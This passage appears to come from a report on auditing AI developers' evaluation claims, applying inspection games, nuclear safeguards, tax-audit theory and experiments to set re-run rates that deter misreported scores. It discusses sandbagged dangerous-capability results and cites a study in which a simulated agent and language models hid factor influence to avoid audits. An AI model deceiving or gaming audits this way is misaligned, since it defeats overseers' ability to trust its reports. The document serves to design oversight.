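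Suppose that a re-run always exposes 80% of false results and never exposes the other 20%. The average *d* is still 0.8, but the probability of exposure over three audits falls from 0.69 to 0.63, and no number of audits can raise it above 0.80. A false result from a model trained to fail a dangerous-capability test probably belongs to the 20%. The checker would need a different kind of test to expose it.

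Repeated audits also help only if the checker can still test the old model. If the developer has already collected most of its gain from misreporting by the third audit, being caught then deters it less than the formula implies.

### Dresher's game

When results arrive one at a time, the developer can watch what the checker does and respond. In Dresher's game, which models this situation, an inspector has a fixed number of inspections to use over a larger number of periods. The other side may commit one violation, in any period, and learns of each inspection as it happens.

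Suppose a checker has one perfect re-run for three quarterly reports. An undetected false report is worth 1 to the developer, exposure is worth −1 and honesty 0. The checker's payoffs are the reverse, so the game is *zero-sum*. The solution is *recursive*, meaning it starts with the last quarter and works back.

In the last quarter, a developer facing an unused re-run reports honestly and gets 0. If the checker has already used the re-run, the developer lies and gets 1. These values fill in the game with two quarters left, where each cell gives the developer's payoff:

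| | Honest report now | False report now |
|---|---|---|
| Checker re-runs now | 1 | −1 |
| Checker waits | 0 | 1 |

The developer gets 1 in the top left cell because it can lie safely in the last quarter. If the checker re-runs now with probability *p*, an honest report is worth *p* and a false one is worth (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 1/3, where the game is worth 1/3 to the developer.

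With three quarters left, the table is the same except that the 0 becomes 1/3, the value just calculated. An honest report is now worth *p* + (1 − *p*)/3 and a false one is still worth 1 − 2*p*. The two values are equal at *p* = 1/4, so the whole game is worth 1/2 to the developer.

So the checker re-runs the first report with probability 1/4. If it still has the re-run, it uses it on the second report with probability 1/3, and otherwise on the third. Overall, the three reports are re-run with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The checker tends to save the re-run for later because it stops deterring once it is used. If the checker instead re-ran each report with probability 1/3, a developer could wait for the re-run and lie afterwards. This plan would fail only if the re-run came last, so its expected payoff would be 2/3.

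von Stengel gives a general solution for this kind of game. If a violation is worth 1, the penalty is *b*, and the inspector has *R* inspections for *T* periods, a single intended violation is worth

C(*T* − 1, *R*) / [C(*T*, 0)*b*^*R* + C(*T*, 1)*b*^(*R* − 1) + … + C(*T*, *R*)]

For *T* = 3, *R* = 1 and *b* = 1, this is 2/(1 + 3) = 1/2, as above. With the running example's gain of 10 and penalty of 40, *b* is 4 and the game is worth 2/7 of the gain, or about 2.9. The larger penalty reduces the developer's expected gain but doesn't remove it, because a developer that has seen the last re-run can misreport without risking the penalty.

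### A fixed quota or a lottery for each report

The fixed quota causes this problem. Suppose the checker instead held a separate lottery each quarter with a 20% chance of a perfect re-run. Lying would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0 in every quarter, whatever had happened before, so the developer would gain nothing by waiting. The checker would average 0.6 re-runs over the three quarters, fewer than the quota of one, and would deter misreporting in each one.

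Separate lotteries make the budget less predictable. About one time in ten, the checker in this example would have to pay for two or three re-runs. Pooling many developers would even out the cost, as with other committed budgets.

When a developer files all its results at once, it can't adjust later reports in response to earlier re-runs, and fixing the number of re-runs works better than running a separate lottery for each result. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* compares the two methods for 100 items, 50 of them bad, at a selection rate of 1%. Drawing exactly one item finds a bad one half the time. A separate 1% lottery for each item finds at least one bad item only 39.5% of the time, because it often selects nothing.

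The checker could also keep its quota and hide its re-runs until the end of the year. If it secretly picked one of the three quarters at random, lying in any quarter would have a one-third chance of exposure and an expected value of −6.7. The checker could do this if it had its own copy of the model, but not if it had to run the test on the developer's computers.

### Repeated violations

In Dresher's model, the developer lies at most once, except in a variant where it lies as often as possible. Von Stengel's model allows the inspectee to plan any number of violations, each with its own reward. The game ends when the inspector catches a violation, but the inspectee keeps the rewards from earlier ones. Rewards can differ because, for example, the last in a series of thefts may provide enough material for a bomb.

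In the three-quarter game with a penalty of 1, a developer that may lie twice can expect a payoff of 3/4 instead of 1/2. The second lie adds less than the first because the developer may never get the chance to tell it. The checker's best schedule is still to check with probability 1/4, then 1/3, then 1, no matter how many lies the developer plans or how many have already succeeded.

This is useful because a checker doesn't know about the false reports it has missed. The result depends on the game ending when the inspector catches a violation, and on the penalty being proportional to the reward from that violation. Von Stengel justifies ending the game there by saying that a known violator would face much tighter surveillance.

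Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, study a violator that can continue after being caught. In their example, a company has 20 truckloads of toxic waste and 20 days, and may dump one load in the river each day. Legal disposal costs half as much as getting caught, and the inspector has staff for only one day. The inspector should inspect with probability 1/2 each day until the single inspection is used. On average this happens on the second day, and the company can then dump freely for the rest of the period.

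Holding inspections back doesn't deter the company, because dumping today doesn't reduce its opportunities to dump tomorrow. It will dispose of its waste legally today only if the chance of inspection today is high enough. The same is true of a developer that files many reports and treats penalties as a business cost. Deterring it on every report requires the full re-run rate on every report, so the checker must either do more re-runs or watch a developer much more closely after its first false report.

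### Detecting violations in time

The IAEA aims to detect missing nuclear material before a state can build a bomb with it, so it bases the frequency of its inspections partly on *conversion times*, its estimates of how long a state would need to turn material into metal bomb components. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, points out that the agency can't afford to meet its timeliness goals at every facility, and that many facilities pose very little risk.

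To model the value of early detection, Avenhaus assumes that a thorough inspection at the end of each year finds any violation. Without other inspections, a state that starts violating on 1 January benefits for the whole year. If a year of violation is worth 10 to the state, only a penalty above 10 deters it.

The inspector can also make one *interim inspection*, a less thorough visit during the year. If it detects every violation already under way, and the state can see when it happens, the best date is the middle of the year. The state can then profit for at most six months, whether it starts in January or just after the visit, so a penalty above 5 is enough. If the visit has only a 50% chance of detecting a violation, the inspector should come after four months, and the penalty must exceed 6.7. An earlier visit gives a violation that starts afterwards longer to run, but it cuts more months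 off a violation it detects.

The inspector does better still if the state can't observe the visit and adjust to it. With perfect detection, the inspector then picks a random date between 1 January and mid-August, with later dates somewhat more likely. A penalty above 3.7 is now enough. Inspections after mid-August aren't worthwhile because the thorough inspection is so close. (These figures leave out false alarms, which Avenhaus includes.)

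### Late re-runs of model evaluations

A developer also gains more from a false score the longer it stands. Suppose the score is worth 10 over the model's twelve months on the market, earned evenly. The developer keeps half of this if exposed after six months and all of it if exposed after twelve. The table gives the required re-run rate at *d* = 0.5.

| Time of exposure | *F* = 40 | *F* = 20 | *F* = 10 |
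|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| After 6 months | 0.44 | 0.80 | none suffices |
| After 12 months | 0.50 | 1.00 | none suffices |

Delaying a re-run does little to weaken deterrence when the penalty is large compared with the gain from misreporting. When the penalty is small, the developer mainly fears losing the gain, and a late re-run can't take back what the developer has already earned.

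Developers often benefit from a score early, perhaps mostly in the week of the launch or on the day a funding round closes. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, distinguish models in which the payoff depends on how long a violation lasts from models in which detection only has to come before a critical date. The second kind fits a funding round better. A checker could borrow the idea of a conversion time by estimating when a false score would bring the developer an irreversible gain, and finishing the re-run before then. Re-runs of dangerous-capability tests should come before release, since harm could follow soon afterwards, even if checks on ordinary benchmarks can wait.

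Unpredictable timing matters more for claims about continuing behaviour, such as a promise that the model on sale is the one the developer tested, than for a score already on file. A developer that knew the date of a check could switch to the tested model for the day, but it couldn't change the score on file. A later section covers field evidence on how companies and officials respond to predictable checks.

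At fuel fabrication plants, the IAEA uses *short notice random inspections*. The operator reports its operating data almost as soon as it has them, and inspectors arrive at random with little warning. The operator therefore has to commit to its figures before it knows whether anyone will check them. Similarly, a checker could ask an AI developer to file a hash of its deployed model every day, then test the public service on random days through ordinary customer accounts.

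### Where the comparison with nuclear material fails

A container of plutonium has a definite mass, and two competent inspectors with good instruments should agree on it within a known error. The IAEA calls a significant gap between the declared and measured amounts a defect. A model has no single score, so a gap between a developer's report and a re-run may mean only that the two set-ups differed. A checker can't treat such a gap as a defect until it has reproduced the developer's set-up.

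Inspectors can also seal a container after measuring it and put a camera in the room. An intact seal shows that nobody has opened the container since, which reduces the need to measure it again. A matching hash similarly shows that a model's files haven't changed, but it doesn't cover the tools, outside services and computers that also affect the score. It also doesn't stop a developer from keeping a second version of the model. States can try something similar by moving material between sites so that inspectors count it twice, and the IAEA responds by inspecting several sites at once. This works because the same plutonium can't be at two sites at once, so it wouldn't work for a model, which can be copied.

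Nuclear accounts also have to balance. Material that enters a plant must leave it, remain in stock or show up as a loss, so a large theft can create a discrepancy even if inspectors never open the right container. Inflating an AI evaluation score leaves no such discrepancy. A checker can look for inconsistent results, such as a model that does badly on easy problems and well on hard ones, but models are uneven enough that this would rarely be strong evidence of misreporting. AI evaluation therefore has to rely more on re-runs than nuclear safeguards rely on sampling, and re-runs are less precise than nuclear measurements.

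## Tax-audit models in which the re-run rate depends on the report or the record

A checker reads the reports before choosing which results to re-run, and some reports are more worth faking than others. Taxpayers gain nothing by overstating their income, so a tax agency has little reason to audit those who report the highest incomes. Allingham and Sandmo's model leaves this out by giving every taxpayer the same chance of an audit. In later models, the audit rate depends on the report, the taxpayer's record, or both.

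### Costly state verification

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asked when a lender should pay to check a borrower's profits. The borrower knows its profit, but the lender can learn it only through a costly audit, which is always accurate. If the lender doesn't audit, the repayment can't depend on the profit, because the borrower would report whichever profit led to the smallest payment. The borrower therefore owes a fixed sum and can pay less only by declaring that it can't afford the full amount, which triggers an audit. Townsend proved that under the best contract of this kind, the lender audits only when the borrower reports low profits. Ordinary debt works this way, since lenders investigate mainly when a borrower defaults.

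Townsend then showed that auditing every default can be wasteful. Suppose a project earns either 100 or 40, and the borrower owes 60 in the good case and 30 in the bad one. A borrower who falsely reports a bad result saves 30 if the lender doesn't audit. If the lender does audit, it takes the whole 100, and the borrower loses the 40 he would have kept by being honest. A risk-neutral borrower is therefore honest once the lender audits 30/70, or about 43%, of reported bad results.

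Border and Sobel (1987) extended the theory of random audits by choosing payments and audit probabilities together to stop people from under-reporting their wealth, as *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) summarises. They assumed risk-neutral taxpayers, whereas Mookherjee and Png (1989) allowed for risk aversion. *Tax Compliance* (Andreoni, Erard and Feinstein, 1998) notes that the best audit rate in one of Mookherjee and Png's examples doesn't fall steadily as reported income rises. With risk-averse taxpayers, the agency may also do best by rewarding people whose audits show that they were honest.

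A checker could use such rewards when the law limits penalties. In the running example (*G* = 10, *F* = 40, *d* = 0.5, and exposure forfeits the gain), suppose a developer receives 10 whenever its result passes a re-run. False reports sometimes pass too, but less often than honest ones. The required re-run rate falls from 0.40 to 0.33, as it would if the penalty rose by 10, but the checker now pays an average of 3.3 per honest report.

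### Audit cut-offs

Reinganum and Wilde introduced the *audit cut-off* to tax research in *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework* (1985). The tax agency audits reported incomes below a threshold at a fixed rate and never audits those above it. They found that such rules do at least as well as auditing everyone at the same rate. If the tax and the fine are lump sums, a cut-off is also the cheapest way to make everyone report truthfully.

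When tax rises with income, an agency with a limited budget may have to tolerate some evasion. In the earlier example of Allingham and Sandmo's model, with a 30% tax and a 60% fine, hiding income stops being profitable at an audit rate of one half. Suppose incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the agency can audit one taxpayer in five. If it audits all reports at the same rate of 0.2, all risk-neutral taxpayers report an income of zero, and audits bring in an average of 6 per taxpayer. If it audits half of the reports below 40 and no others, people with incomes below 40 report honestly and everyone else reports exactly 40. Revenue rises to 9.6 per taxpayer, compared with 15 if everyone were honest.

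This rule requires unusually strong commitment, because everyone the agency audits is honest and it does not audit a large group that it knows is cheating. Andreoni and colleagues also describe an equilibrium without commitment, in which all taxpayers hide the same amount, just enough for an audit to recover its cost.

The cut-off is the best rule only under restrictive assumptions. According to Andreoni and colleagues, taxpayers must be risk-neutral, fines must be proportional to the tax evaded, and the distribution of incomes must meet a technical condition. The rule also favors the rich, because a person earning 100 in this example pays no more than a person earning 40.

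### Setting a rate for each report

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* extends this approach to welfare benefits, loans and other settings where people may misreport to get a larger payment. In its simplest example, an honest low type receives 1 and an honest high type receives 2. A low type that falsely claims to be high receives 2 but pays a penalty of 4 if audited. If the agency audits "high" claims with probability *p*, the false claim is worth 2 − 4*p* on average, which equals the honest payoff of 1 when *p* is 0.25. Low types report honestly at any higher audit rate. "Low" claims need no audits because nobody gains by making a false one. If half of the applicants are high types, the agency has to audit only slightly more than 12.5% of all claims.

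If the agency chooses a rate slightly below 0.25, every low type claims to be high. The agency then has to audit about a quarter of all claims, twice as many as before, and its payoff in the example drops from nearly 1.9 to about 0.25. At exactly 0.25, low types are indifferent between honesty and lying, so any mixture of the two is possible. A checker should therefore set its rate a little above the threshold.

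With more than two types, the audit rate for each report is

(payment for that report − value of misreporting elsewhere) / penalty

This makes every false report worth the same, so nobody can gain by switching from one lie to another. To keep everyone honest, the agency makes that value no higher than what the lowest type receives for telling the truth. Suppose we add a top type that receives 3 and keep the penalty at 4. "High" claims still need an audit rate of 0.25, but "top" claims need 0.50. If the agency audited "top" claims at only 0.25, a false one would be worth 2 to a low type, twice what that type receives for telling the truth.

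The agency may not want to deter all misreporting. In one of the paper's simulations, when most applicants are of the highest type, the best policy lets everyone claim that type because the audits needed to enforce honesty would cost too much. The paper also finds that if penalties don't rise faster than payments in percentage terms, the agency gains nothing by waiting to see the mix of reports before it sets its audit rates. Under that condition, a checker could publish its re-run rates in advance.

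### High scores and low scores

Developers gain from faking high scores on benchmarks they use for marketing. Suppose first place on a benchmark is worth 10 to a developer, second place is worth 8 and lower places are worth nothing. With the running example's penalty and detection power, a checker should re-run 40% of claims to first place, 33% of claims to second and none of the rest. If it checked only claims to first place, a developer could falsely claim second place and gain 8 without risk, just as a taxpayer can avoid an audit by reporting an income exactly at the cut-off.

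Developers can gain from faking low scores on dangerous-capability tests. The US Supplemental Security Income program creates a similar incentive to underreport, because it pays only people who report less than $2,000 in countable assets. If every score below a safety threshold saves the developer the same amount and re-runs are perfect, the formula gives the same re-run rate for all scores below the threshold and zero for scores above it.

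Real re-runs detect large lies more easily than small ones, which changes the best rates. On the 500-question benchmark from earlier, with a threshold of 75%, a developer whose true score is 75% or more has to understate it by at least 5 points to report 70%. The table, which leaves out false alarms, shows the re-run rate needed to deter such a developer when avoiding the safeguards is worth 10.

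| Reported score | Smallest lie to be deterred | Detection power | Required re-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 2 points | 0.18 | none suffices |
| 70% | 5 points | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| 67% | 8 points | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| 60% | 15 points | 1.00 | 0.20 |

It therefore makes sense for assessors to concentrate on results near a threshold, as long as they still re-run lower scores at a rate of 0.20. The checker could require safeguards for scores within about 2 points of the threshold, as if the model had crossed it. Developers whose models truly score just below the threshold would then be tempted to tell small lies, but those lies would do less harm.

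A high score on a hacking test may attract customers in computer security, while a low score may spare the developer the cost of safeguards. Suppose a high or low score is worth 10 more to the developer than a middling one, which requires safeguards and attracts no customers. Out of 100 reports, 40 are low, 20 are middling and 40 are high. To deter only deflation, a checker would re-run 16 of the low reports. To deter misreporting in both directions, it would have to re-run 32 reports, nearly as many as the 40 it would re-run if it ignored the scores. If it planned only for inflation, it would leave the low scores unchecked, and developers could deflate their results freely.

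The two incentives can also offset each other. A developer that reports a low score when its true score is high saves 10 on safeguards but loses 10 in sales. The incentives offset only if customers and regulators see the same score. If the developer could use a strong harness for its sales brochure and a weak one for the regulator, it would get both the savings and the sales. The checker should therefore ask developers to file every version of a result they give to anyone, so that it can compare the versions without re-running the evaluation.

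A developer may also be able to avoid a check by leaving out a result. If it is allowed to skip a dangerous-capability test and launch anyway, it doesn't need to fake a low score. The checker therefore has to treat a missing result as a type of report and make sure the developer gains no more by omitting a result than by reporting it honestly.

### Keeping some checks independent of the report

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied audits whose likelihood depends on what the model reports. A language model answers a question and then reports, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced the answer. To check a part, the verifier changes it three times and records how often the answer changes. The model's penalty grows with the gap between its report and that frequency.

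If the verifier mostly checks the parts that the model reports as important, the model can avoid a loss by reporting that a part has no influence, because that part is never checked. Even an honest report loses a little when checked, since three trials give only a rough estimate. Zhang and colleagues calculated which reports would give a simulated agent the highest payoff on 4,000 examples. The agent reported 63.1% of the parts truthfully and falsely reported the other 36.9% as having no influence. With a bonus for each checked part that it had reported as important, the agent exaggerated the influence of 63.1% of the parts. It was completely truthful when the checks didn't depend on the report.

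The verifier could still target most of its audits. When it distributed 10% of its audit budget without regard to the report (a *report-independent floor*) and kept the total number of checks the same, about 98% of the agent's reports were truthful. Real language models also switched between hiding and honesty when they saw the expected reward for each choice, but they adapted much less when they had to work out the rewards from a description of the audit rule.

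The 10% figure depends on how noisy the checks are. Zhang and colleagues prove only that a large enough floor makes honesty better than hiding everything. They use simulations to rule out partial lies. If changing each part altered the answer half the time, the floor under their formula would have to be above 25% with three trials per part, but only about 9% with ten.

The figure also doesn't carry over directly to test scores. The simulated agent lied to avoid a small loss from noise, whereas a developer may lie to win customers or avoid safeguards. Suppose a checker re-runs 40 of 100 results and picks 10% of those re-runs, or 4, at random from all 100. A result that attracts no other attention has a 4% chance of a re-run, which in the running example deters only lies worth less than about 0.8. If a developer could gain 2 from a result that looked unimportant, every result would need a nearly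 10% chance of a re-run. The checker should therefore base the floor on the most that a developer could gain from an unimportant-looking result.

Random re-runs also help the checker learn which reports are suspicious. For decades the IRS audited a random sample of taxpayers and used the results to build a secret formula that scores tax returns for likely errors. According to Andreoni and colleagues, the random audits found an average of only $289 in extra tax in 1988, against more than $5,500 for an ordinary audit. But without them, the IRS would have known little about the errors it was missing. Keeping the formula secret made it harder for taxpayers to tailor their returns to it.

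### Rates that depend on the developer's record

A checker can also re-run more of the results filed by developers it has caught misreporting before. Winston Harrington analysed such a scheme for environmental regulation in 1988. The regulator puts firms in two groups, inspects the second more often and fines its violators more heavily. A firm caught breaking the rules in the first group moves to the second, and a firm in the second that passes an inspection has some chance of moving back.

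*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) gives a numerical example. In the first group, the chance of inspection is 20% and the fine is 50. In the second, they are 50% and 300, and a firm that passes an inspection has a 90% chance of returning to the first group. Compliance costs 200 per period. The expected fine in the second group is only 150, so a firm that looked only one period ahead would never comply. But a firm that values each period's costs at 90% of the previous period's does better by complying in the second group, because only then can it return to the first. Starting in the second group, its total expected cost is about 877, compared with 1,500 if it never complied. Harrington called this extra incentive "enforcement leverage".

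Once the firm is back in the first group, it breaks the rules again. In the long run it complies 31% of the time, and the regulator inspects it 29% of the time. If the regulator inspected every firm at a flat rate of 29%, none would comply, even with a fine of 300. Making firms wait longer to return can raise compliance. If the chance of returning after a passed inspection falls from 90% to 25%, compliance rises to 62% and the inspection rate to 38%. If that chance falls to 10%, firms give up on returning and never comply.

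Joseph Greenberg's 1984 scheme has a third group for habitual offenders, who can never leave it. Cason and Gangadharan note that this can reduce violations dramatically. In the running example, a flat re-run rate would have to be 20% if re-runs were perfect. Under Greenberg's scheme, the checker instead re-runs only 2% of reports in each of the first two groups and all reports in the third. A developer caught in the first group moves to the second and returns to the first once it passes a re-run. If it is caught in the second, it moves to the third.

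A developer that files a report each month, and values next month's payoff at 99% of this month's, will lie in the first group until it is caught, then report honestly in the second until it passes a re-run. Half of its reports are true, although the checker re-runs only one in fifty. At a flat rate of 2%, every report would be false. Greenberg's scheme is therefore useful to a checker that can't re-run enough reports to deter all lying, but the full rate is still necessary if every report must be true.

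Regulators' experience gave economists a reason to study such schemes. The US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violations it finds, and the expected penalties are small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms comply much of the time. Economists call this the Harrington paradox. *Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation, that the agency tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. High compliance with few inspections therefore does not prove that firms fear being moved to a worse group.

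### Few developers, long gaps and false alarms

Record-dependent schemes rely on what a developer expects to lose in later reports. If the developer in the last example filed once a year and valued next year's payoff at 90% of this year's, the checker would have to re-run at least 18% of reports in the first two groups to get the same behaviour, barely less than the flat rate of 20% that makes every report honest. A developer that may go bankrupt before its next release cares even less about its record.

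The checker can instead re-run a developer's older results after catching it misreporting once. Cason and Gangadharan point out that this is usually impossible for pollution, because an inspector can't measure last year's emissions today. Old AI evaluations can be re-run if the developer has to keep its old models. Suppose a developer has filed five false results worth 10 each, and catching one leads the checker to find them all. With perfect re-runs and a separate penalty for each false result, a re-run rate of 4.4% is enough to make the five lies unprofitable. If the developer has lied only once, the rate must still be 20%.

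*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* assumes so many applicants that no single one affects the mix of reports, which doesn't fit the small number of leading developers. Extending the model to a finite number of applicants remains an open problem. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies a finite group of which the principal can audit only a few members. Its best scheme combines targeted random audits with changes to what each member receives. A benchmark site could similarly rank unverified scores lower, which would reduce the gain from faking them.

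False alarms are a serious danger when firms cannot leave a group once they are placed in it. If inspections sometimes accuse the innocent, every honest firm in Greenberg's scheme eventually ends up among the habitual offenders, and the regulator then has to inspect everyone all the time. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and a re-run rate of 2%, an honest developer would file an average of 21,000 reports before entering that group. At a re-run rate of 40%, the average would fall to 1,050 reports, or a little more than four years for a developer reporting 20 results a month. An appeal that cut the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise the average at the 40% re-run rate to about 100,000 reports.

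In a two-group scheme, an honest developer can at least return to the lightly inspected group. Harford (1991), in *Measurement error and state-dependent pollution control enforcement*, analyses a version in which errors affect both the fines and the moves between groups. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, proposes moving firms into the heavily inspected group at random and releasing them only when an inspection finds them compliant. This takes fewer inspections than Harrington's scheme. It also suits a checker with noisy re-runs, because a false alarm can't move an honest developer into the heavily inspected group, though it can delay the developer's release.

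## How people and trained AI agents respond to inspection in experiments

The models described so far assume that developers and checkers work out their best responses correctly. Experimenters have tested similar assumptions by paying volunteers to play thieves, inspectors and taxpayers. More recently, researchers have trained two AI models together, one to do a task and the other to audit the work.

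### Heavier penalties in the laboratory

Theory predicts that if inspectors can't commit to an inspection rate, a heavier penalty reduces inspections and leaves offences unchanged. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) tested this on 196 people. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) appears to analyse the same data.

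Participants at the University of Leipzig first earned money in a quiz. Half then became potential thieves and the other half inspectors. In each of 30 rounds, a computer paired potential thieves, who could steal from each other, and assigned an inspector to each. A theft gave the thief 5 points and took 10 from the victim. An inspector could spend 5 points to check the assigned participant and received 10 for finding a theft. A detected thief kept the 5 points but lost 6 as a penalty in half of the rounds and 25 in the rest.

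Theft breaks even at an inspection rate of 5/6 (83%) under the low penalty and 5/25 (20%) under the high one. Inspection breaks even when half of the potential thieves steal, whatever the penalty. The table compares these predictions with preliminary estimates from Rauhut's 2006 conference slides.

| | Predicted, penalty of 6 | Predicted, penalty of 25 | Predicted change | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
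| Inspection rate | 83% | 20% | −63 points | −15 points |
| Theft rate | 50% | 50% | none | −21 points |

When the penalty rose, inspections fell by only about a quarter of the predicted amount. Theft also fell, contrary to the theory. Inspectors checked too rarely when the penalty was low and too often when it was high. Thieves responded sensibly, stealing more than half the time under the low penalty and less under the high one.

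Rauhut compared the choices with a learning model called *fictitious play*, in which players respond to their opponents' average past behaviour, and found that people learned only slowly. Rauhut and Junker simulated players who misjudged others' behaviour and players who made some decisions at random. They concluded that real people do both, and that penalties deter because people are less rational than game theory assumes.

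A slow checker would have the same effect in the running example (*G* = 10, *d* = 0.5, and exposure forfeits the gain). If the penalty rises from 40 to 90, the equilibrium re-run rate falls from 40% to 20%. A checker that made only a quarter of that cut would still re-run 35% of reports, and the developer would lose 7.5 on average from a false report. Misreporting would stay unprofitable until the re-run rate fell to 20%. The Leipzig experiment doesn't show how long that would take, because each penalty lasted only 15 rounds.

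### Rewards for honesty

Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, uses "strategic incentive effect" for the theoretical claim that a player's incentives change only the other player's behaviour. This suggests that rewarding honesty could increase misreporting. Suppose the checker in the running example can't commit to a re-run rate and pays 10 from its own budget whenever a report passes a re-run. Re-running an honest report then costs it 11 instead of 1. In equilibrium, 73% of reports are false, compared with 10% without the reward.

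People who play inspection games repeatedly seem to do better than this. In one experiment, employers could reward or punish workers with or without inspecting them first. Rewards were more effective than sanctions, and employers who could use both relied mainly on rewards. But these employers could build a relationship with a worker, which is hard for a checker that draws reports by lottery. A reward for passing a re-run therefore still needs a separate fund, so that paying it doesn't discourage the checker from re-running.

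### What people infer from a penalty

The thieves in Leipzig could learn the inspection rate from experience. *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) studied people who knew the penalty but not the chance of detection. In each group of three, drawn from 675 participants, one person could take 1,500 points intended for the German Red Cross. In some groups, one of the other two members set the penalty and the other set the detection probability. In others, one person set both, or a computer drew the penalty at random. Penalties ranged from 100 to 1,900 points and detection probabilities from 25% to 85%.

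When people chose the penalty, heavier penalties came with higher detection probabilities, the opposite of what the inspection game predicts. The people who chose the detection probability had to pay for it and earned nothing from catching anyone, so they must have had a motive other than money. In the Leipzig game, inspectors earned money from each theft they found.

Potential takers didn't anticipate this pattern. About 34% expected detection to rise with the penalty and 33% expected it to fall, so the average guess hardly changed with the penalty. Their guesses were wrong by 33 to 38 percentage points on average. Heavier penalties still reduced taking. In the fitted model, a person who expected weak detection in a group with two separate enforcers had a 74% chance of taking at a penalty of 100 and a 32% chance at 1,300.

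A developer that reads about a larger fine may likewise infer nothing about how often the checker re-runs reports, so a checker that wants its re-run rate to deter misreporting should publish the rate. Very small fines may increase misreporting. In a 2012 experiment, Schildberg-Hörisch and Strassmair found that small sanctions deterred people less than no sanctions, apparently because the sanctions weakened people's reluctance to do wrong.

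### Forty years of tax experiments

In a typical tax experiment, participants receive or earn income, decide how much to declare, and pay a fine if a random audit finds undeclared income. *40 Years of Tax Evasion Games* (Alm and Malézieux, 2020) combined data from 70 papers, covering 16,467 participants and more than 250,000 decisions. On average, participants declared 65% of their income. They declared everything in 45% of decisions and nothing in 19%.

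Participants were more honest than the deterrence condition predicts. The average audit rate was 20%, and the average fine was twice the evaded tax, on top of the tax itself. At those averages, evading €1 of tax gains a participant 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = €0.40 on average, so a risk-neutral participant would declare nothing. With that fine, evasion stops being profitable only when the audit rate reaches one third. The comparison is rough because individual experiments used different combinations of audit rate and fine.

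A newer experiment shows the same gap more directly. Fedeli, Bloise and Costarelli (2026), in *Tax policy levers and taxpayer decision-making*, had 106 students in Rome make 45 income declarations each, knowing that the audit rate was 50%. The fine was between 25% and 60% of the evaded tax, again on top of the tax. Evasion would have been profitable on average at any audit rate below 80% with the lowest fine, or below 62.5% with the highest. Yet students declared 75% of their income on average, and declared all of it in 53% of decisions.

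Some of this honesty may come from risk aversion or a dislike of lying, and some from the experimental setting. Alm and Malézieux describe an experiment by Cadsby, Maynes and Trivedi in which participants declared about half of their income when the instructions left the choice to them, and nearly all of it when they were instructed to pay. A checker therefore shouldn't assume that developers will be more honest than their incentives imply.

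According to a 2018 review by Malézieux, about 80% of tax experiments find that a higher audit probability increases compliance, and about 70% find the same for a larger fine. In the combined data, both make people more likely to declare all their income, and each has a stronger effect when the other is high. But among people who still evade, a larger fine reduces the amount they declare, and this reduction grows with the audit rate. This may be because strong enforcement makes the more cautious evaders comply, so those who still evade are the boldest. If developers behave similarly, a stricter scheme could lead to fewer false reports but larger lies in those that remain.

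Higher tax rates reduce compliance, even though most experiments base the fine on the evaded tax. In Fedeli and colleagues' experiment, raising the tax rate by 10 percentage points lowered the probability of full honesty by 2.8 points, while raising the penalty rate by 10 points increased it by 2.1. Under the deterrence condition, a penalty of four times the gain deters large and small lies equally well, but participants in these experiments evaded more often when they had more to gain. Penalties set as a multiple of the gain may therefore deter large lies less well than small ones.

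The evidence on targeted audits is limited because 88% of the observations came from experiments with random audits. Two of the targeted rules increased compliance compared with random audits, and the others made no significant difference.

### After an audit

In many experiments, people declare less income just after an audit. Researchers call this the *bomb-crater effect*, after soldiers who shelter in fresh craters because they think another shell is unlikely to land in the same place. Fedeli and colleagues found that participants declared about 9 percentage points less of their income in the round after an audit, although the next audit was just as likely as before.

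People may have thought another audit was unlikely, or been trying to win back money they had just lost. Nobody asked participants what they expected, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. The organisers also told participants that audits were randomised to keep the rate at 50%, which some may have taken to mean that audits would even out. In 2022, Kasper and Alm questioned whether the effect exists.

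A developer that thinks a recent re-run makes another less likely is right if the checker has a fixed quota and has just used part of it. If the checker holds a separate lottery for each report, this belief is wrong, but it can still lead the developer to misreport. In the running example, a developer that believes its chance of another re-run has fallen from 40% to 20% would value a false report at 5, when it is actually worth 0. The checker could compensate by doubling the re-run rate to 80%, but it would be much cheaper to publish past draws, including cases where the lottery picked the same developer twice in a row.

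Experience also changes how people respond to penalties. In Fedeli and colleagues' experiment, each combination of tax and penalty rates lasted nine rounds. In the first round, a penalty rate 10 points higher went with a declared share about 6 points higher, but by the ninth the difference was only about 3 points. Bruttel and Friehe (2010), in *On the path-dependence of tax compliance*, compared people who faced the same audit rate and fine. Those whose audit rate or fine had changed earlier made different declarations from those who had faced the same rules throughout. The re-run rate a checker chooses in its first year could therefore still influence reports after the rate changes.

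### Hiding the audit rate

Tax agencies rarely publish their audit rates, perhaps hoping that uncertainty will frighten people. Alm and Malézieux find that theory and the few laboratory experiments on whether it does are both largely inconclusive. In a 2012 experiment unrelated to taxes, DeAngelo and Charness kept the expected fine constant and found that uncertainty about the chance of punishment increased deterrence.

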